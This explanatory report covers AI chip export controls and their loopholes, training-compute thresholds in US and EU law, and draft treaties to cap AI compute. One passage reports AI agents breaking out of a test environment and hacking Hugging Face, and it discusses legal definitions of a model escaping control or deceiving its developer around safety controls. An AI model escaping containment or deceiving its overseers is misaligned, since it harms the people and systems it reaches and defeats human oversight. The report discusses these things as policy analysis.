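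Even so, a classifier can only check the model's inputs and outputs. A request to mark every armored vehicle in an aerial image looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or straight to a drone's controls. To tell the two uses apart, OpenAI's cleared engineers would have to know what the department had connected to the model. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if they found a breach.

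## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted which chips Chinese companies can get to train and run AI models. They are the longest test so far of limits on AI computing power. The controls are unilateral, and China never accepted them. They leave American computing power unrestricted and give China nothing in return, so China has a strong reason to look for ways around them.

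The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, planned to propose its technical limits to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. Agreement was unlikely because the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member. The American rules still reach many foreign chips because they cover products made abroad with American technology. The US government has no inspectors in Chinese data centers, so it relies on the records of the companies that make, sell and house the chips, and it can fine those companies or cut them off.

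The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) attributes the rules to a concern that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China build better weapons and surveillance systems. The controls directly limit the capability of chips, but they limit the capability of models only indirectly, since what a model can do also depends on how many chips the developer has and how well it uses them.

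### A slower link

Under the rule of October 7, 2022, a chip needed a license for export to China only if it met two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length (the number of binary digits in each number it processes), had to be at least 4,800. Second, it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more across both directions and all connections (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The bureau would normally refuse the license.

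Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 on the first test and exactly 600 on the second. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed and a slower link. It did the same with its next chip, the H100:

| Chip | Speed × bit length | Link (gigabytes per second) | License needed under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
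| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The link mattered to the drafters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a slower link costs less than the table suggests. Suppose the chips spend 80% of each training step calculating and 20% exchanging data. Cutting the link from 900 to 400 makes the exchange 2.25 times as long, so the whole step takes

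0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25

times as long. An H800 would then train a model 25% more slowly than an H100, and programmers can recover some of that by letting the chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with software that it wrote to make the most of the slower links.

The rule therefore blocked the A100 but allowed a newer chip with three times its processing speed. Nvidia complied with the rule openly. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so the company could choose whichever condition was easier to fail.

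### The formulas of 2023

The bureau published its fix for the loophole in October 2023, and most of it took effect on November 17. The bureau had refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment, but the loophole still gave them about a year to buy A800s and H800s.

The new rule dropped the link speed and used two measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

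TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimeters

Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's TPP by reporting its speed in a different number format. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 either way.

The density limits address a different workaround. A manufacturer might divide an H100 into four small chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and leave the customer to connect them. But each small chip would have the same density as the H100, about 19, which is far above the limits. To stay under them, a manufacturer has to spread modest performance over a large area of expensive silicon.

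Exporting chips in the highest tier requires a license. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the tier below as a "gray zone", in which the exporter must notify the bureau before shipping and the bureau can intervene. The A800 and H800 fell into the top tier.

The density tests apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, so that gamers can still buy graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but its TPP of about 5,300 was high enough to require a license anyway. In December 2023 Nvidia released a version for China with a TPP of about 4,700. Buyers can put gaming cards in a data center however the cards are marketed, although they are less convenient there because they have less memory and no fast links.

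### The H20

Nvidia's next data center chip for China, the H20, could do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. With an area of 814 square millimeters, its density was 2.91. It passed under every threshold:

| A data center chip falls under the rule if it has | The H20 has | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | 51% below |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.91 | Density 51% below |
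| TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | 2,368 and 2.91 | TPP 1.3% below |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | 2,368 and 2.91 | Density 9% below |

The last two rows describe the gray zone. The H20 fell outside it, so Nvidia did not even have to notify the bureau. The H20 was an H100 with much of its circuitry switched off. The unused silicon still counted toward the chip's area, which kept its performance density low. Naval architects in the 1920s similarly designed cruisers to fit a 10,000-ton limit.

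The rule no longer counted the link, so the H20 got back the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. It also left out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) if it is serving one user at a time. So

most tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

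For a model that takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100, with a memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, could produce at most 48 tokens per second. An H20, with 4,000, could produce at most 57. The H20 was therefore almost 20% faster at this task, despite having only 15% of the H100's TPP. It was much worse at training, where a company would need six or seven H20s to replace one H100, and it lost its advantage when a server answered many users at once. But companies were starting to build models that reason at length before they answer, which generate far more tokens.

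The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. The controls covered memory sold separately, so they did not stop Nvidia from shipping the same memory attached to an H20 chip.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced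 Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This time the government set the limit to fit the chips it wanted to allow, which included AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, an outside laboratory must test the chips, and buyers must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) also reports a 25% tariff.

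### Renting chips abroad

The 2022 rule covered shipments to China, so a Chinese company could have chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country. The 2023 rule closed this route by requiring a license for any company that had its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent did, wherever the company itself was located. It also extended the license requirement to more than 40 countries that might pass chips on. After the bureau stopped enforcing a different rule in May 2025, some companies apparently doubted that the headquarters test still applied. On May 31, 2026, the bureau issued guidance that it did (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting high-end processors through their operations in countries like Malaysia.

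When a company rents chips in another country, the chips stay in somebody else's data center and only data crosses the border. For years the bureau advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). So Chinese companies moved their computing abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell.

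The AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau stopped enforcing in 2025, would have made this harder. The Biden administration issued it in its last days. The rule capped most countries' chip imports at a total of 790 million TPP each, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 50,000 H100s. Countries under the cap would have had less computing power to rent out. The Trump administration dropped the rule after companies and allies protested, and took a year and a half to replace it.

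Renting chips left the United States some leverage, because the owner of the chips can cut a customer off. In early November 2026, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

Smuggling, unlike using a loophole, violates the controls. Smugglers send controlled chips to China without a license, usually by lying about who will receive them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell smuggling from the use of a loophole. The White House has accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of using restricted American chips in servers in Thailand. If a Thai company bought such servers for its own business and rented them out, this was probably a loophole under the interpretation that most lawyers then accepted. If the company bought them on Moonshot's behalf,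 it needed a license under the 2023 rule.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a license from anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, or moves them within or between foreign countries, while knowing that they will go to a data center that gives covered companies "a significant volume of computing power". Being aware of a high probability that they will go to such a data center counts as knowing. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

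A data center that already has its chips also needs a license if it later starts serving covered companies on this scale. Data centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in all. National Law Review converts this into hardware:

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
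|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A limit on the number of chips would have grown looser with every new generation of chips, as the limits on missile launchers did when each missile got more warheads. A limit measured in TPP allows fewer chips as they get faster. It doesn't account for better software, but it starts low. A cluster of 757 H100s running at 40% of top speed for 90 days would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 at which some laws on training begin to apply.

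The bureau counts computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers access through a middleman, so a license is needed even when the data center's direct customer is allowed but uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

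A chip seller that wants to show it did not know about a Chinese user has to collect the data center's checks on its customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew. Refusing to answer therefore counts against the data center, which can lose its supply of chips, whereas in Laos in 1962 the side that kept inspectors out also prevented them from finding a violation.

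A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other measures. The rule also makes it harder for factories outside China to produce advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The Financial Times, cited by ChinaTalk, reported that the chip makers TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

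### What the new rule leaves open

The rule's most surprising omission is data centers in the United States. It covers exports and movements within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licensed supplier to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent the same number in Virginia from an unlicensed supplier. ChinaTalk expects the bureau to fix this.

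The rule also exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a user sees. The definition covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, and it excludes systems that generate new content. But the same chips can run either kind of system. The Chemical Weapons Convention also exempts permitted purposes, but it requires the amount to fit the purpose, and the chip rule has no comparable test. ChinaTalk quotes the analyst Chris McGuire's warning that a broad reading of the exemption would be "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The exemption could matter a lot because DayOne, which runs the two largest data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor that serve Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes the company is ByteDance, the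 owner of TikTok.

Companies could also spread their chips across sites. A provider with 700 H100s for Chinese customers at each of 100 unconnected sites would have 70,000 in all without crossing the threshold at any site. That arrangement would be poor for training one large model, which requires the chips to work together, but it could be good enough for running models that answer users' questions.

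Finally, the rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting advanced models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The government had never enforced those controls, so little changes in practice, but a company that could not ship the chips to China may now face fewer restrictions on sending a model trained on them.

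### Whether the bureau had the power

Lawyers disagree about whether the bureau may regulate renting. Congress gave it authority over exports of goods, software and technology. The bureau supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend that authority to cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22, Introl reports, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that the legal basis for parts of the new rule is unclear. The bureau probably has clearer authority to restrict the sale of chips to a data center than to tell a foreign operator which customers it may serve with chips it already owns.

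The bureau also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and the bureau now reads this to include a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If the claim succeeds, much of what was treated as a loophole was a violation. But Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing power was not an export. They look weaker still because the bureau told genuine data center operators in its May 2026 guidance that they did not have to stop using the chips they had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

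### How much computing power China rents

ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. These figures are rough, since its April estimate, made before it rebuilt its model, was more than a third. Rented chips have a higher share of the computing power that can train the most advanced models, about a third, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, nearly 1,600 times the new rule's threshold.

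About 94% of the overseas computing power that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor. This should make the rule easier to enforce, since officials can start with those sites. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have nearly doubled the rented total. The bureau returned the applications without a decision.

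ChinaTalk calculates that for every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, China's most advanced computing power will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would add five or six months. The range of possible results is wide, mainly because nobody knows how many licenses the bureau will grant or how much computing power China will still get through middlemen.

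### The dispute over enforcement

A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security told Quartz in May that it would "continue to enforce export controls rigorously", and the bureau has imposed large penalties. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the machines it had shipped through Korea to a blacklisted company in China, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026). But those shipments took place in 2021 and 2022. A penalty that comes four years later may deter a large American company with a reputation to protect, but it is less likely to deter a middleman that can close down. By then a Chinese developer will have trained several generations of models on the chips the middleman supplied.

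ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department wants to enforce the new rule. In its announcement, the department credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and critics accuse the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling action against smuggling. A week after the rule came out, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump, although the government had not finished investigating where some of the company's chips had gone. The bureau expects only about a hundred more license applications a year, and the rule doesn't list any factors for deciding them. An administration that wanted to please Nvidia or Beijing could approve most of them without changing the rule.

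### Whether the controls have worked

In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure, arguing that they had reduced American companies' sales and given Chinese chip makers a reason to catch up. Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but his argument has some merit, because cutting off imports gives domestic producers a protected market. The United States tried to prevent this substitution from the start by including in its 2022 controls the tools that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, such as processors with features of 16 nanometers or smaller. If the tool controls work, Chinese companies will want more domestic chips than Chinese factories can make.

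The evidence mostly suggests that the controls have limited China's computing power. Introl reports data suggesting that they have widened the American lead. Chinese companies have rented more than a million chips' worth of computing power abroad, which they probably would not have done if they could have bought enough at home. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom ChinaTalk cites, found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The companies could only have rented or smuggled these chips. This means that the controls had serious gaps, but also that the best Chinese developers still depended on American chips.

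The US lead in AI models is harder to attribute to the controls than its lead in computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the lead in models is narrower because a company that is behind can learn from published methods, steal a rival's model or train its own on the rival's answers, a technique called distillation. All of these take less computing power than being first. But a company that has copied a model still needs chips to run it for millions of customers, and the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low enough to cover many of the data centers that would run it.

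## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The chip rules limit the hardware a company can get. AI safety laws in the United States and Europe instead set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers may exceed a threshold, but they then take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting accidents.

### Estimating the total

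For most language models, two numbers are enough for a good estimate. During training, the chips perform about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, or weights. Two of the six go into predicting the next token and four into working out the correction. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 training operations.

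The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A developer would need about 32,500 H100s, running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $140 million.

A developer plans all these figures before it starts training, so it knows in advance whether a run will cross a legal threshold. A government can therefore demand precautions before the model exists. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defense of them, adds that many alternatives, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. Large runs are also expensive, so most startups fall below a compute threshold.

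### The thresholds and the duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26, when no model on the market had crossed it. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10^26, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

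| Rule | Threshold | Company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10^26 | None | Report training plans, security and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | 10^26 | None | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
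| SB 53, large frontier developers | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Similar to California's |

The California law took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A large developer in California can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to qualify as a large developer.

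Unlike the American thresholds, the European one only creates a presumption. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. This makes the EU rule closer to a capability-based limit than the American ones.

### What counts toward the total

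When lawmakers first wrote these thresholds, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used roughly 99% of a model's training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025, industry observers put the share used by later stages at 10 to 20%. The most important of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. As the later stages grow, it matters more which compute a law tells developers to count.

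The 2023 order referred only to the computing power used to train a model and did not list the stages. Later laws are more precise:

| Computation | EU AI Act | California, and New York since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Changing someone else's model | The company making the change generally takes on the duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used more than 10^26 |
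| Answering users | Does not count | Does not count |

Carnegie Endowment (2025) confirms that California's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whether it also includes generating synthetic data is unstated, and this could decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 for generating synthetic practice problems. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 with the practice problems, which is above the 10^26 threshold, and 9.5 × 10^25 without them, which is below it.

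The rule on changing someone else's model also allows a lot of additional compute. Under the one-third test in the Commission's guidelines, a company could take a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and use another 10^25, as much as the EU threshold, to improve it without becoming responsible for it as a new provider.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder questions. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law could count the wasted operations or ignore them. Future models may keep learning while people use them, so that training never clearly ends. A company might also use a covered model to invent a better algorithm and then train a successor below the threshold. Each question has several reasonable answers, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the one that lowers its compute total.

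### Capability that the total leaves out

Chinese developers have used distillation to follow American ones, but a company can also distill its own models. A large "teacher" model writes training examples for a smaller "student". Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and writes 1 trillion tokens. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 10^24 operations. A student with 50 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which uses another 3 × 10^24. The student's total, including the operations used to generate the synthetic data, is 4 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. The teacher may have taken 10^26 operations or more to train, but those don't count toward the student's total under either the EU or the California text.

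The first version of New York's AI law covered distilled models, which a threshold on training compute can miss. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the provision applied to such smaller models if they cost at least $5 million. The state removed it in March 2026 to match California's wording, which gave developers consistent rules but ended the protection against distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on American progress.

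A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training compute that the law counts. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Running a hundred copies of a small model on parts of the same problem doesn't count toward the legal threshold either.

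### How fast the threshold erodes

Even without these techniques, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need

10^26 ÷ g^t

after t years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale in order to compare models over time, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. Other estimates are much higher. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for the figure in its title, while a discussion of its data gives 16-fold to 26-fold for some levels of capability and reasons why even that may be too high.

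| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

These rates apply to matching a level of capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Part of the gain comes from distillation. Still, the pace is plausible. DeepSeek's V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It beat the largest Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks with about an eleventh of the compute. This is only one pair of models, and Meta had chosen a less efficient design, but V3 fell below both legal thresholds while Llama exceeded the European one.

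This had happened at the frontier too. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that many used considerably less and that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

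"Most" allows exceptions, and the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If any Claude model did, Anthropic is a frontier developer in California and has to meet the law's company-wide duties, but it would not have to publish the report required for individual models if they fall below the threshold. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the disclosure is stronger evidence against a fixed threshold than against monitoring compute.

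Before the disclosure, critics worried mainly that fixed thresholds would catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and Maldonado cites a projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030. Those forecasts may still come true, but a law can cover hundreds of large, unremarkable models and miss a smaller one that is more dangerous.

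Nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that Anthropic designed its models to avoid regulation. Its engineers wanted better models and improved them within the limit, as American and Soviet engineers did when they put extra warheads on each missile. As a result, the threshold lost much of its meaning.

### A hack that California did not count

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

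That may be right, but another condition in the law could explain the result. A model's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident can also qualify if a catastrophic risk materializes or if the model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A hack that hurt nobody might meet none of these conditions even if the model had been trained with 10^27 operations, in which case a lower compute threshold would have made no difference.

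### Using the threshold as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds want to use them to find models that deserve a closer look, and do not claim that they measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them this way and letting evaluations determine which precautions a developer must take. Transformer makes the same case and points out that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be slow and would bankrupt many startups.

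This answers the complaint that some large models are harmless, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to run a round of tests. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. Transformer's plan was to raise the threshold over time if the models above it proved safe. If dangerous capabilities are coming to require less compute, regulators may need to lower it instead, a question Transformer deliberately left open.

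Transformer also argues that no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. An outright lie does seem unlikely, but a developer could legally stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, leave synthetic data out of its total or distill a larger model that it never releases. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since developers usually keep these totals secret. Kaplan's figures, for example, surprised people who had been estimating Claude's training compute for years.

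### Lowering or indexing it

According to IT之家, Anthropic regarded a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law and may take efficiency into account. California's legislature dropped a proposal to let the attorney general adjust who SB 53 covers and settled for annual recommendations from a state department, so any change there needs another vote.

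A formula could lower the threshold automatically. But if it divided the threshold by six every year, the threshold would drop from 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^22 operations in five years. A training run of that size would cost about $18,000 at the rental price above, so the law would then apply to university groups and hobbyists.

Kumar and Manning consider tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. They expect that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This keeps the number manageable, but it favors efficient developers. If the largest runs now use around 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. A regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer has a commercial reason to hide.

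David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he says it is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first objection. Anthropic's framework addresses much of the second by combining the threshold with a revenue or spending test, which would exempt a small company that trains one fairly large model. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

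The framework also foresees replacing compute with capability tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test models above the threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. These consequences are much heavier than those of SB 53, so developers would have more to gain by staying just under the threshold.

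Capability tests can be gamed as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer new duties, the developer has a reason not to look for it. A half-hearted test can also miss what a determined user would find. Outside testers reduce this problem if they get full access to the model, but they still need a rule for deciding which models to test. If that rule is a compute threshold, dangerous models below it can still go untested.

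### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these counting problems by regulating companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to all of a company's risky activities. For example, a company might have to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, so lawyers would not have to argue about whether an updated model was a new one. The law could also cover poor protection of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an employee, neither of which depends on model size.

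The obvious way to avoid such a law is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham division would be easy to spot. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's. Relabelling research spending looks like a more serious problem. The same chips can train models and serve customers, so a company could record some research as the cost of running a product. This could help a company that spends $1.1 billion avoid the law, but would hardly help one that spends $10 billion.

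A $500 million revenue threshold would miss a new laboratory that can train a leading model with investors' money before it has anything to sell, while a spending threshold would cover it. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses a spending test, covering any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, reserves its full licensing system for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, as thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2*.

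Spending shows which companies are at the frontier, because they keep spending as efficiency improves, but it is a poor guide to who can build something dangerous. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the $140 million run would cost $23 million a year later and $4 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their law would miss small developers if dangerous capabilities spread this way, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that restrictions on possessing powerful models would work without close international coordination.

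Another option is a mixed law that would cover a company's whole business once it had either trained one model above 10^26 operations or spent enough money. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that pass both its compute test and its revenue test, so a company can avoid them by staying under either one, just as Nvidia got the A800 past the 2022 chip rule by slowing its chip-to-chip link. To avoid the mixed law, a company would have to stay under both limits. However, the mixed law would also cover more companies, including some that pose little risk.

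## Draft treaties that would cap AI computing power

American and European laws impose extra duties on developers who train models above certain compute thresholds, but still allow the training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would ban training above a threshold worldwide. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Their draft would stop the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, until researchers can show how to continue safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though the researchers acknowledge that neither has the political will for it yet.

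### The ceilings on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability but use training compute as an available proxy. They define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. The treaty would presume that anyone who trains AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

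| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
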